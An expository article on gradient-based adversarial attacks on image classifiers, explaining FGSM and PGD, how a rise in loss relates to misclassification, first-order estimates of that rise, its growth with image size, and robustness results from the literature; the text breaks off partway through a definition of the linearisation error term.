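# How loss increase relates to misclassification under gradient-based adversarial attacks

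## What does a gradient-based attack do, and what counts as an error?

An adversarial attack on a classifier is a small, deliberate change to an input that makes the predicted class wrong. In the best-known examples, an attacker changes each pixel of a photograph too slightly to notice, and a network that had labelled the photograph correctly now gives it another label. Many of these attacks are gradient-based. They use the classifier's loss, a number that measures how badly the prediction fits the true label. The attacker computes how the loss responds to each input value, then changes the values in the direction that raises it. The loss can rise without making the predicted label wrong, so loss increase and misclassification need separate definitions.

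### From scores to losses

A classifier takes an input, such as an image stored as a list of pixel values, and computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class. It predicts the class with the largest logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. The probabilities are therefore positive and add up to one.

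A classifier with the classes cat, dog and fox might give a picture of a cat the logits 2, 1 and 0. Softmax divides the exponentials of these logits (7.39, 2.72 and 1) by their sum, 11.11, which gives probabilities of 0.665 for cat, 0.245 for dog and 0.090 for fox. The classifier correctly predicts cat.

The cross-entropy loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the true class, here −ln 0.665, or 0.41. It approaches zero as that probability nears one and grows without limit as the probability nears zero. The 0-1 loss is much coarser, since it is one for any wrong prediction and zero for any right one. Its average over a test set is the error rate. The margin is the true class's logit minus the largest other logit, which is 2 − 1 = 1 in the example. A negative margin means the prediction is wrong.

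Now let an attacker alter the picture, first a little and then a little more:

| Picture | Logits (cat, dog, fox) | Probability of cat | Cross-entropy | Margin | 0-1 loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.0, 1.0, 0.0 | 0.665 | 0.41 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Smaller change | 1.6, 1.4, 0.0 | 0.495 | 0.70 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Larger change | 1.4, 1.6, 0.0 | 0.405 | 0.90 | −0.2 | 1 |

The smaller change raises the cross-entropy by 0.30, but the attack fails because the label is still "cat". When the cross-entropy rises by another 0.20, the label changes to "dog".

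### The attacker's problem and its substitute

The attacker must stay within a perturbation budget, written ε, which caps the size of the change in some norm. Without this limit, the attacker could simply replace the picture with a photograph of a dog. The usual choice for images is the l-infinity norm, which is the largest change to any single value. With an l-infinity budget of 8/255, each colour value on a scale from 0 to 255 may change by at most 8 levels. The l2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, so a large change to a few pixels can have the same l2 norm as a slight change to all of them.

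The attacker's actual goal is to find a change δ, no larger than ε, that makes the model assign x + δ to a class other than the true class y. Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, write this as maximising the 0-1 loss over all changes no larger than ε. The maximum is one if any of these changes causes a misclassification and zero otherwise.

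Gradient methods cannot solve the problem in that form. Raising the dog logit in the example from 1.00 to 1.01 leaves the 0-1 loss at zero, as would any other tiny change. The loss is flat almost everywhere and jumps where the true class's logit ties with the largest rival. Its slope is zero on the flat parts and undefined at the jump, so an attacker cannot use it to choose which pixels to change. The same increase in the dog logit raises the cross-entropy by about 0.0025. Because the cross-entropy has a nonzero slope here, the attacker can use the chain rule to calculate which direction to change each pixel.

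So attackers solve a substitute problem:

maximise L(x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here L is a surrogate loss, a differentiable stand-in for the 0-1 loss. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) formulate the attack this way in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, with cross-entropy as the typical choice of L.

Finding the allowed input with the highest cross-entropy is not equivalent to finding one that the model misclassifies, and Robey and colleagues explain why. Machine learning has long used surrogate losses for training, where the aim is to make the error small. Cross-entropy is, up to a constant factor, an upper bound on the 0-1 loss, so reducing it far enough also reduces the error. An attacker instead tries to increase the error, and raising an upper bound does not necessarily raise the quantity it bounds. The allowed input with the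 highest cross-entropy may still be correctly classified even when another allowed input is misclassified. This is one reason researchers have proposed other attack losses, including some based directly on the margin.

### One step: FGSM

The simplest attack on the substitute problem is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced:

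x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y))

The attacker runs the image through the network and computes the loss against the true label. Keeping the weights fixed, the attacker then uses backpropagation to compute the derivative of the loss with respect to each pixel value, rather than with respect to the weights as in training. The attacker adds ε to every pixel value with a positive derivative and subtracts ε from every one with a negative derivative, regardless of the derivative's size.

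Discarding the sizes looks wasteful, but it follows from the budget. An l-infinity budget lets every value move by ε regardless of what the others do, so if the loss were linear in the input, the best plan would be to spend the full allowance everywhere, even on pixels that hardly matter. Their effects add up. A picture from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that the effect on a linear unit can grow in proportion to the number of inputs while the largest change to any one of them stays the same. (The total rise has a simple formula in terms of the gradient's dual norm, which the next section derives.)

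For logistic regression, a two-class linear model, FGSM is exact, meaning that no other change within the budget increases the loss more. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s in the MNIST digit set. It misclassified 1.6% of the original images and 99% of the attacked ones, at a budget of 0.25 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. For a deep network, the single step relies on the loss staying close enough to linear over a distance of ε.

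The attack can cause misclassification even with a poor gradient. *Prior Convictions* (Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry, 2018) tested the one-step attack on 1,000 images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The attack used the correct gradient sign for only a randomly chosen 20% of the values and random signs for the rest, yet the classifier still got more than 60% of the images wrong.

### Many steps: PGD

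When the loss surface is curved, one long step can overshoot or go in the wrong direction. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short steps instead. The name comes from minimisation, but the attacker uses the method to increase the loss. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made PGD the standard attack and treated FGSM as a crude one-step attempt at the same maximisation problem. For an l-infinity budget, the procedure is as follows.

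1. Choose a random starting point within the budget, by adding to each input value a number drawn uniformly between −ε and ε.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input at the current point, not at the original image.
3. Take the sign of each coordinate and multiply by a step size α, usually well below ε.
4. Add the step. If any value has now strayed more than ε from the original, move it back to the edge of the budget. This is the projection. Pixel values must also stay within the valid range.
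5. Go back to step 2, for a fixed number of rounds.

Under an l2 budget, the step is instead the gradient divided by its length, and the projection shrinks the whole perturbation to length ε if it is longer. Under either budget, the gradient determines only the step's direction, so a step covers the same distance whether the loss is nearly flat or steep.

A restart repeats the whole run from a new random point, and the input counts as misclassified if any run succeeds. Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of size 0.01 on MNIST within a budget of 0.3. They attacked a network they had trained on PGD-perturbed images. It classified 98.8% of unperturbed test digits correctly. Its accuracy was 95.6% under FGSM, 93.2% under PGD with 40 steps and one start, and 89.3% under PGD with 100 steps and 20 restarts. Accuracy fell further for their CIFAR-10 network, from 87.3% without an attack to 56.1% under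 FGSM and 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD.

The network is the same in each of those comparisons, and only the search improves. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly under attack. An estimate from any particular attack is therefore an upper bound on the true value, because a stronger attack may find errors that a weaker one missed.

Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of a handful of test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. Yet using 20 restarts instead of one lowered accuracy against 40-step PGD on MNIST from 93.2% to 90.4%. Presumably some images end up so close to a tie between two classes that a tiny difference in loss determines whether they are misclassified.

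FGSM and PGD both need the model's gradient, so they require full access to the model (a white-box attack). An attacker who can only query the loss can estimate the gradient by slightly changing one input value at a time, but this is slow. Ilyas and colleagues count 268,204 queries for a single gradient on the Inception v3 image classifier. The attacker then uses the estimate in the same PGD update.

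### Any wrong class, or a chosen one

Everything so far describes an untargeted attack, which succeeds if the prediction is wrong in any way. A targeted attack must produce a particular class t. The attacker then lowers the loss computed against t, where the untargeted attacker raises the loss computed against y. As the survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) sets out, the one-step version changes only the label and a sign:

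x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, t))

To make the model classify the cat as a fox, the attacker would lower the loss against the label "fox", which starts at −ln 0.090 = 2.41. If the model predicted "dog" instead, the targeted attack would fail, though the same result would count as a success for an untargeted attack.

Targeting can also help an attacker who will accept any error, because trying each wrong class in turn searches the allowed region in different directions. On the MNIST network above, Mądry and colleagues' targeted attack with 40 steps and one start reduced accuracy to 92.7%, slightly below the 93.2% left by the untargeted version. Below, "loss rise" always means the rise in loss against the true class, whichever loss the attacker optimized.

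### Loss rise, accuracy drop and vulnerability

Several measures of an attack's effect on a whole data set are easy to mix up. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2019) gives definitions that distinguish them.

The loss rise on an input is the loss after the attack minus the loss before it. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues call its average over the data "adversarial damage", and the definition works for any loss. With cross-entropy, adversarial damage is the average of differences like the 0.30 and 0.50 in the cat example. With the 0-1 loss, it is the drop in accuracy caused by the attack.

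Adversarial vulnerability is the probability that some change within the budget alters the predicted class. Unlike the accuracy drop, it does not use the true label, and it counts every input for which such a change exists, even if a given attack fails to find it.

The accuracy drop therefore can never exceed the vulnerability. An input adds to the drop only if its prediction changes from right to wrong, and vulnerability includes every such change of class. Vulnerability also includes inputs that were misclassified to begin with and can move to the right class or a different wrong one, which add nothing to the drop.

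Suppose a classifier gets 900 of 1,000 images right. A perfect attacker working within the budget can make it get 600 of those 900 wrong, and can change the predicted class on 80 of the 100 images it already got wrong. Accuracy falls from 90% to 30%, a drop of 60 points. Vulnerability is 68%, because the attacker can change the predicted class on 680 of the 1,000 images. The 8-point gap comes from the 80 images that were already wrong, so it can never be larger than the original error rate.

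Simon-Gabriel and colleagues note that the drop in accuracy equals the vulnerability if the classifier was perfect before the attack, because then every change of class creates an error. The classifier need not be perfect, as long as no input it initially misclassified can change class. For the two to be equal, the attack must also find every possible error. Real attacks miss some, so the measured drop is smaller than the vulnerability even for a perfect classifier.

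### Error rates in 2014 and now

In the first FGSM experiments, Goodfellow and colleagues attacked three undefended networks and recorded each network's error rate and the average probability it assigned to its wrong answers. The softmax classifier is a single linear layer followed by softmax. A maxout network is a deeper model whose units each output the largest of several linear functions.

| Model | Data | Budget | Error rate under FGSM | Average confidence |
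|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow softmax classifier | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

The perturbation budgets are large. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that 0.25 is acceptable on MNIST because the digits are almost pure black and white, so people can still read them after the attack. The CIFAR-10 budget applies to rescaled pixel values, so it is not directly comparable with the 8/255 used in later work.

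The confidence column gives a lower bound on the loss. The maxout network gave its wrong answers an average probability of 97.6%, leaving an average of at most 2.4% for the true class. Its average cross-entropy on those errors was therefore at least −ln 0.024, or about 3.7. In the cat example, the label changed to dog at a loss of 0.90. So the attack drove the maxout network's loss far past the point where the label changes, yet that network made fewer errors than the shallow classifier, whose confidence was lower.

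The current benchmark is *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard from Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues that ranks defended image classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. It also accepts results from attacks that outside researchers tailor to a particular model, and aims to show the best known estimate of each model's accuracy under attack. On CIFAR-10, with an l-infinity budget of 8/255, a network with ordinary training correctly classifies 94.78% of unperturbed images and 0.00% of attacked ones. The leading entry, which Bartoldson and colleagues published in 2024, correctly classifies 93.68% of unperturbed images and 73.71% of attacked ones. It still ranked first in the ranking given in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026).

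Most defended models do considerably worse. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that 98 of them from this track average 87.49% accuracy without an attack and 53.44% with one. Bunzel names a different model, MeanSparse, as the most robust, at 75.28%, but the table by Croce and colleagues lists it second, at 73.10%. The most likely explanation is that Bunzel used the plain AutoAttack result and that a tailored attack later found more errors.

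For the leading entry, accuracy drops from 93.68% to 73.71%, or about 20 points. The model was already wrong on the other 6.32% of the images, and we can't tell from these figures how many of those could change class. Its vulnerability is therefore between about 20% and 26% if the attacks found every possible error, and may be higher if they missed some.

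## How much does an attack raise the loss, to first order?

Near any given input, a smooth loss is almost linear. Write g for the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which is the list of derivatives that the attacker gets from backpropagation. The first-order Taylor expansion is then

L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + g · δ

where g · δ multiplies the change in each input value by the matching derivative and adds up the products. This sum approximates the loss rise, so an attacker who trusts the approximation should make it as large as the perturbation budget allows. Unlike the original maximisation problem, this one has an exact solution.

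### The best perturbation for each budget

Under an l-infinity budget of ε, each product gᵢδᵢ is at most ε|gᵢ|. The FGSM step, ε · sign(g), reaches this maximum for every input value, so no other perturbation within the budget raises the linearised loss more. The increase is ε‖g‖₁, where ‖g‖₁ is the l1 norm of the gradient, the sum of the absolute derivatives.

An l2 budget caps the length of δ at ε, so changing one pixel more leaves less room to change the others. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, g · δ is at most ‖g‖₂ times the length of δ, with equality when δ points along g. The best perturbation is therefore εg/‖g‖₂, which changes the most sensitive pixels most and raises the loss by ε‖g‖₂. An l1 budget caps the sum of the absolute changes at ε. The attacker does best by changing only the most sensitive value, which raises the loss by ε times the largest |gᵢ|.

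One rule covers all these cases. The dual norm of lp is lq, where 1/p + 1/q = 1 (with 1/∞ counted as zero), and

first-order estimate of the loss rise = ε‖g‖_q

The identity is a standard tool of robust optimisation, the mathematics of planning for worst-case errors in data. *Robust Upper Bounds for Adversarial Training* (Bertsimas, Boix and colleagues, 2021) applies it to neural networks. The identity ignores the valid range of pixel values. A pure white pixel cannot get brighter and a pure black one cannot get darker, so an attacker can make slightly fewer changes to an image with many such pixels.

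FGSM finds the optimal perturbation for logistic regression even though the loss is not linear, as Haldar and Song (2023) show in *On Neural Network Approximation of Ideal Adversarial Attack*. The loss depends on the input only through a weighted sum of its values, and it keeps rising as that sum moves toward the wrong class. The optimal attack therefore moves the sum as far as the budget allows, which the sign perturbation does. The first-order estimate of the loss increase is still too low, because the logistic loss curves upward and rises faster than its tangent.

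### A worked example

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values. If the derivative of the loss with respect to each one has magnitude 0.002, the l1 norm of the gradient is 3,072 × 0.002 = 6.14. With a budget of 8/255, or 0.0314, the first-order estimate of the loss increase is 0.0314 × 6.14, or about 0.19. An increase of this size would raise the cross-entropy of the cat picture in the previous section from 0.41 to 0.60 and lower the probability of "cat" from 0.665 to about 0.55, so the model would still classify the picture correctly.

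No pixel value contributes more than 0.00006 to that rise. The attack works because all 3,072 contributions have the same sign. If each value instead moves up or down by 8/255 at random, with equal probability, most of the contributions cancel. A sum of 3,072 random signs typically has a size of about √3,072, or 55, so the loss changes by about 0.0035, and it falls as often as it rises. The attack therefore has about 55 times the effect of random noise that changes every value by the same amount. In general the factor is √d, where d is the number of input values.

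The l2 norm of this gradient is 0.002 × 55.4 = 0.111. A perturbation that changes every value by 8/255 has a Euclidean length of 1.74, and an l2 attacker limited to that length raises the loss by 1.74 × 0.111, which is again 0.19. The two results match exactly only because the derivatives all have the same size. If their sizes vary, the l2 attacker can concentrate on the sensitive pixels and raise the loss somewhat more, by about 25% if the derivatives follow a normal distribution.

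Real gradients vary far more than this. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba, 2024) reports the gradient's average l1 norm on 10,000 ImageNet images for several public models. For Swin-B, an image-classifying transformer, the average was 3,892 after ordinary training and 37 after training on attacked images. At a budget of 4/255, these norms imply first-order loss increases of at least about 61 and 0.59, with the exact values depending on how the pixels are scaled. A cross-entropy increase of 61 would divide the true class's probability by e⁶¹, so the larger figure is better read as a sign that the loss is very steep than as a forecast of the actual increase.

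### Confidence shrinks the gradient

The gradient of the cross-entropy has a simple form. Write f_k for the logit of class k, q_k for its softmax probability and c for the true class. The loss is

L = −ln q_c = −f_c + ln(Σ e^(f_k))

Its derivative with respect to a wrong class's logit is q_k. With respect to the true class's logit it is q_c − 1, which equals minus the total probability of the wrong classes. The chain rule then gives

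∇L = Σ q_k (∇f_k − ∇f_c), summed over the wrong classes k

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues derive the same expression but print it with the opposite sign, which doesn't change its norm. Each bracket is the direction in input space along which a wrong class gains fastest on the true one. The weights are the wrong classes' probabilities, which add up to 1 − q_c, so the norm of the gradient is at most 1 − q_c times the largest bracket norm.

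In the cat picture, with logits of 2, 1 and 0, the weights are 0.245 for dog and 0.090 for fox. If the logits were 10, 1 and 0, the weights would be about 0.00012 and 0.00005. With the same logit gradients, the first-order estimate would be almost 2,000 times smaller, so the rise of 0.19 in the worked example would become 0.0001, even though the dog and fox logits would be just as sensitive to the pixels. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues point out that rescaling all of a network's weights by a constant changes the cross-entropy, and so the loss rise, without changing any classification.

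An input with a higher loss does not always have a larger rise in loss under attack. *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget* (Fakorede, Atsague and Tian, 2024) states as a theorem that it does for first-order attacks, and uses this to argue that confidently classified training images should get larger budgets. The proof borrows a lemma that a higher loss implies a larger gradient, which is a tendency at best. The weights on the logit-gradient differences do grow with the loss, but the differences themselves also vary from one input to another. Suppose there are two classes, and one input's true class has probability 0.5, which gives a loss of 0.69. If its logit-gradient difference has norm 1, its loss gradient has norm 0.5. A second input's true class has probability 0.9, which gives a loss of only 0.11, but its logit-gradient difference has norm 10.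 Its loss gradient therefore has norm 1, twice that of the first input.

### Why the rise grows with image size

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues show that the effect of an attack grows as √d, where d is the number of inputs to a unit. This corrects the rate of d that Goodfellow and colleagues gave for a linear unit, because in practice networks are built so that units with more inputs have smaller weights.

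A comparison across image sizes needs budgets that count as equal. If an attacker changes every value by ε∞, the lp norm of the perturbation is ε∞ · d^(1/p), so Simon-Gabriel and colleagues set

ε_p = ε∞ · d^(1/p)

An l-infinity budget then stays the same at every image size, while an l2 budget grows as √d. This choice also keeps the perturbation's Euclidean length a constant fraction of the image's.

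If a typical derivative has size s, the lq norm of the gradient is about d^(1/q) · s, and multiplying by the budget gives ε∞ · d^(1/p) · d^(1/q) · s. The exponents 1/p and 1/q add to one for every choice of norm, so the first-order estimate is about ε∞ · d · s. The estimate stays bounded as images grow only if the derivatives shrink at least as fast as 1/d.

Under standard initialisation the derivatives shrink more slowly. A sum of d independent terms has d times the variance of one term, so for a neuron that adds up d weighted inputs, practitioners draw the starting weights with a variance proportional to 1/d to keep the output on a steady scale. A typical weight then has size 1/√d. The weights are this neuron's derivatives, so the estimate grows as d/√d = √d. The coin-toss example had the same factor for the same reason. The starting weights are small enough to keep a sum of unrelated contributions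 steady, but an attacker gives all the contributions the same sign.

Theorem 4 in the paper extends this to fully connected networks with ReLU units, which pass on positive values and output zero otherwise. It assumes the following:

- Every weight has mean zero and variance 2/n, where n is the number of inputs to its neuron (a scheme known as He initialisation).
- Weights in different layers are independent, and different weights at the same neuron are uncorrelated.
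- Each ReLU is active half the time, regardless of the weights.

The weight assumptions hold by design in a freshly initialised network, and the one about ReLUs is usually a good approximation.

In the proof, the derivative of a logit with respect to one pixel value is a sum over all the paths from that value to the logit. Each path contributes the product of the weights along it, or zero if it passes through an inactive ReLU. When the sum is squared and averaged, the products of different paths drop out because the weights are uncorrelated and have mean zero. Each remaining term has a factor of (2/n) × (1/2) = 1/n for every layer its path crosses. With one hidden layer of h neurons, there are h paths from each input value, and each contributes (1/d) × (1/h), so the total is 1/d. A wider layer adds paths, but its smaller weights exactly offset them, and the effect of an extra layer cancels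 in the same way. Each logit's derivatives therefore have a typical size of 1/√d, whatever the depth and width. So do the loss's derivatives, which combine the logits' derivatives with coefficients that do not depend on d.

Theorem 5 gives the same result for general feedforward ReLU networks, including convolutional ones. The full result requires the paths from every pixel to the output to pass through the same collection of layer sizes, which is true of convolutional networks except near the image border. Without this symmetry, the theorem still holds for l2 budgets. For square images, √d is proportional to the side length, so going from 32 × 32 to 224 × 224 pixels should multiply the first-order rise in loss by seven.

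The theorems do not cover two common components. Residual connections, which carry a layer's input past it unchanged, violate the assumption about weight variance, though Simon-Gabriel and colleagues expect the same principles to apply. Average pooling uses fixed weights of 1/n, which are smaller than the random weights of about 1/√n and so dampen the gradient. In theory, a network that shrinks its image to a single pixel by average pooling alone would avoid the growth with d. In a test on CIFAR-10 with 20 trained networks of each type, those with average pooling were more robust than those with strided convolutions or max-pooling, but less robust than predicted. Their gradients were about ten times as large after training as at initialisation.

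### Does the growth survive training?

The theorems describe untrained networks, so they matter in practice only if something like their conclusion holds after training. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels per side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying neighbouring pixels, which adds input values but no information. They trained a separate convolutional network for each size, with the same number of parameters, and spaced out each filter's weights so that the filter covered the same part of the picture at every size.

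After ordinary training, the average l1 norm of the gradient on test images still grew in proportion to √d. Vulnerability to PGD grew with it, while accuracy on unperturbed images did not depend on image size. When PGD-perturbed images were included in the training data, stronger perturbations made the gradient norm grow more slowly with image size, until it no longer depended on size. Accuracy on unperturbed images held steady at first and began to fall at about the perturbation strength where that dependence disappeared. For a given accuracy, PGD-trained networks were about equally vulnerable however much the images had been enlarged.

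Copied pixels are an artificial case, so Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also shrank about 80,000 real photographs from ImageNet, grouped into 12 merged classes. Vulnerability depended on image size in much the same way. PGD training now reached a better balance between accuracy and vulnerability on the full 256-pixel images than on the shrunken ones, presumably because the extra pixels carried real detail.

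On the training images, however, gradient norms fell steadily after about 50 passes through the data and no longer depended on image size, even without PGD training. On test images they kept rising. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest that, away from its training points, a network reverts to the gradients it had at initialisation. The difference may also arise because, in the cross-entropy formula, the wrong classes get almost no weight on training images once the network is almost certain of their labels.

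Later theory supports the result for random networks. In *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities*, Daniely (2025) proves that in many such networks, a perturbation of about 1/√d of the input's length can flip the sign of the output. An input with values of ordinary size has a length of about √d, so the perturbation needs only a roughly constant length. An l2 budget scaled as above grows with √d, so it is eventually sufficient as inputs get larger. Because Daniely's result is about the sign of the output itself, it does not depend on a linear approximation of the loss. As Daniely recounts, Bartlett and colleagues had already proved that a single gradient step finds such a perturbation in random fully connected networks. In the convolutional case, though, d is the number of values at each position rather than in the whole input. A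 colour photograph read pixel by pixel has only three values at each position, which is too few for the guarantee to mean much.

Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) ran the best recent test on trained networks and real images, in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*. They shrank high-resolution pictures to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels per side and trained 192 networks, covering four architectures, three data sets and several defences. For each network, they recorded the mean squared change per pixel value needed to fool it on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. From 64 to 400 pixels, this figure fell about sixfold for the most robust models on a food data set, and more than twentyfold on the task of identifying which AI generator made a picture.

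If the loss rise needed for an error stays the same, growth as √d would predict a fall by a factor of 39. The side length grows 6.25 times, so the necessary change per value shrinks by a factor of 6.25 and its square by a factor of 39. The observed fall is smaller than that for the most robust models, and ranges from a factor of 6.5 to about 130 among the undefended networks on these two data sets. The direction of the effect is therefore well established in trained networks, but √d is at best a rough guide to its size.

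The cause is still in dispute. Several theorists have argued that adversarial examples follow from the geometry of high-dimensional space, where almost every point lies close to any region of reasonable volume. Their theorems assume that the data spread fairly evenly through the space, and Simon-Gabriel and colleagues object that images don't. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested the assumption by estimating the volume of a box that just contains all the images of a class. As resolution rose, the box shrank at least exponentially relative to the space of all possible images, and at realistic perturbation sizes the geometric bound they examined became meaningless. This counts against the geometric theorems as they stand, but it doesn't establish that the networks are the cause, and Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave that question open.

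### Training on one-step attacks as a gradient penalty

The first-order estimate also explains what a network learns from one-step attacks. Suppose that for each training input x the trainer adds an attacked copy x + δ, where δ is the best first-order perturbation of size ε, and averages the two losses. Substituting the estimate gives

½[L(x) + L(x + δ)] ≈ ½[L(x) + L(x) + ε‖g‖_q] = L(x) + (ε/2)‖g‖_q

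For small ε, adding attacked copies to the training data is the same as training on the original inputs with a penalty on the dual norm of the gradient (Simon-Gabriel et al., Proposition 3). The penalty has weight ε/2, or ε if the training data contains only attacked copies. FGSM examples correspond to a penalty on the l1 norm, and one-step l2 attacks to a penalty on the l2 norm, which Drucker and LeCun proposed in 1991 as double backpropagation. Random noise adds no such penalty to first order, because its contributions to g · δ average to zero.

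Simon-Gabriel and colleagues checked the equivalence by training CIFAR-10 networks with each method at many strengths. When they plotted gradient norm, vulnerability and accuracy against ε, the curves for FGSM-style training nearly coincided with those for the l1 penalty, and the l2 versions also matched. After rescaling by d^(1/p), the l1 and l2 curves nearly coincided too. Even PGD training, which takes several steps, gave similar results. But the attack in these tests was small, changing each value by at most 0.5% of the pixel range, or about 1.3/255.

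The two methods differ more at larger budgets. Bertsimas and colleagues report that the gradient penalty generally does worse than training on adversarial examples, and they attribute this to the strong curvature of the loss. They get better results by linearising the logits instead, since in a ReLU network these are exactly linear over small regions. For each wrong class, their method takes that class's logit minus the true class's logit, adds ε times the dual norm of the difference's gradient, and computes the cross-entropy from the increased differences. The result is meant to overestimate the loss under attack. On networks for 46 tabular data sets, it exceeded the loss under PGD in 99% of checks at l-infinity budgets between 0.0008 and 0.01, but in only 79% at a budget of 1.

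Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues extended the comparison to ImageNet. They trained a Swin transformer on unperturbed images with a penalty on the l1 norm of the gradient, and compared it with one trained on three-step PGD examples at a budget of 4/255.

| Training | No attack | AutoAttack, 1/255 | AutoAttack, 2/255 | AutoAttack, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% |
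| PGD, three steps | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% |

The accuracy gap widens from 0.4 to 4.5 points as the budget grows, which is expected because the equivalence holds only for small ε. The gap might be wider at 1/255 and 2/255 if the PGD network had been trained for those budgets. The penalty needs about 63% as much computing time per batch as PGD training, because it replaces the search for an attack with one extra differentiation.

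That extra differentiation depends on smooth units. A ReLU's slope jumps from zero to one, so the gradient that the penalty should shrink does not change smoothly. When Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues applied the penalty to a ResNet-50 with ReLUs, ordinary accuracy collapsed and robust accuracy barely improved. After they replaced the ReLUs with GeLUs, which are smooth, the penalty worked almost as well as PGD training. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also used ReLUs, but the penalty caused no such trouble in their networks, perhaps because the budgets were smaller and the images simpler.

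## How accurate is the first-order estimate?

The first-order estimate takes the gradient at the original input and assumes that it holds all the way to the attacked one. The true loss rise is

L(x + δ, y) − L(x, y) = g · δ + R(δ)

where R(δ) is the remainder, the part of the rise that the linear approximation leaves out. For the best first-order perturbation, g · δ equals the estimate ε‖g‖_q.

The rise in loss from x to x + δ also equals the average slope of the loss along the straight line between them, multiplied by the length of that line. The first-order estimate uses the slope at x instead of the average, so it is too low if the loss gets steeper along the line and too high if the loss levels off.

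The slope of the loss changes because cross-entropy is a curved function of the logits, and the logits of a deep network are curved or kinked functions of the input.

### The curve of the loss function

A two-class linear model isolates the effect of the loss function because its logits are linear in the input. If m is the margin, the cross-entropy is ln(1 + e^(−m)), and its slope with respect to m is minus the probability of the wrong class.

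If an input has a margin of 4, the wrong class has a probability of 0.018, and the loss is also 0.018. If an attack then lowers the margin by 6, to −2, the gradient gives the new margin exactly but underestimates the rise in loss. The first-order estimate of the rise is 6 × 0.018, or 0.11, while the true rise is 2.11, almost 20 times as much. The estimate implies that the model gives the true class a probability of 88% after the attack, but the actual probability is 12%.

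The size of the error depends on where the input starts. In each row below, the attack lowers the margin by 6.

| Margin before | Margin after | First-order rise | True rise | True rise ÷ estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 0.00027 | 0.018 | 66 |
| 4 | −2 | 0.11 | 2.11 | 20 |
| 0 | −6 | 3.00 | 5.31 | 1.8 |
| −2 | −8 | 5.28 | 5.87 | 1.1 |

The estimate is accurate for inputs the model already misclassifies but very inaccurate for those it classifies correctly with high confidence, which are the ones an attacker wants to change. In this model, it never overestimates the increase in loss, because the loss curves upward. The loss also cannot rise by more than the margin falls, because its slope is never steeper than 1.

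The error in the first-order estimate affects only the predicted increase in loss, not the attack, since FGSM still finds the best perturbation for a linear model. To predict the increase, one can linearise the logits instead of the loss, as Bertsimas and colleagues do.

### When the network's gradients change

In a deep network the gradient of the margin also varies from point to point. For two classes, with p as the probability of the wrong class, the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the input are

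∇²L = p(1 − p) ∇m ∇mᵀ − p ∇²m

The term p(1 − p) ∇m ∇mᵀ comes from the curvature of the cross-entropy. It grows with the square of the margin gradient's norm and can only curve the loss upward. The term p ∇²m comes from the network's own curvature and can curve the loss either way, so a deep network's loss can also be lower than the first-order estimate. Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues give the same decomposition for any number of classes in *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (2022), and use it to explain why training a network to have small gradients also, unexpectedly, makes its loss less curved.

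If moving a distance r changes the gradient by at most Kr, the remainder under an l2 budget of ε is at most Kε²/2. Halving the budget then halves the estimate but quarters this bound, which is why the estimate improves as budgets shrink. Networks with ReLU units don't satisfy this condition on the gradient, because the gradient of the loss can jump wherever a ReLU's slope does. *Adversarial LassoNet* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that they do, and relies on the condition to train a feature-selection model.

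The first-order estimate can fail even for a single unit. Suppose the loss is the output of one ReLU whose input is −0.001. The gradient is zero, so the estimated increase is zero for every perturbation budget, but raising the input by 0.03 gives a loss of 0.029. The remainder is the entire increase, and beyond the kink it grows linearly with the perturbation rather than quadratically. A real network has many thousands of such kinks, and each one usually changes the gradient only slightly, so the loss can look smooth at a coarse scale even though it has zero curvature at almost every point.

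### Worst-case measures of the remainder

Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable Input Gradient Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, define an error term that works with or without kinks:

ω(ε) = the largest value of L(x + v) − L(x) − v · ∇L(x), over all inputs x and all v with ‖v‖ ≤ ε

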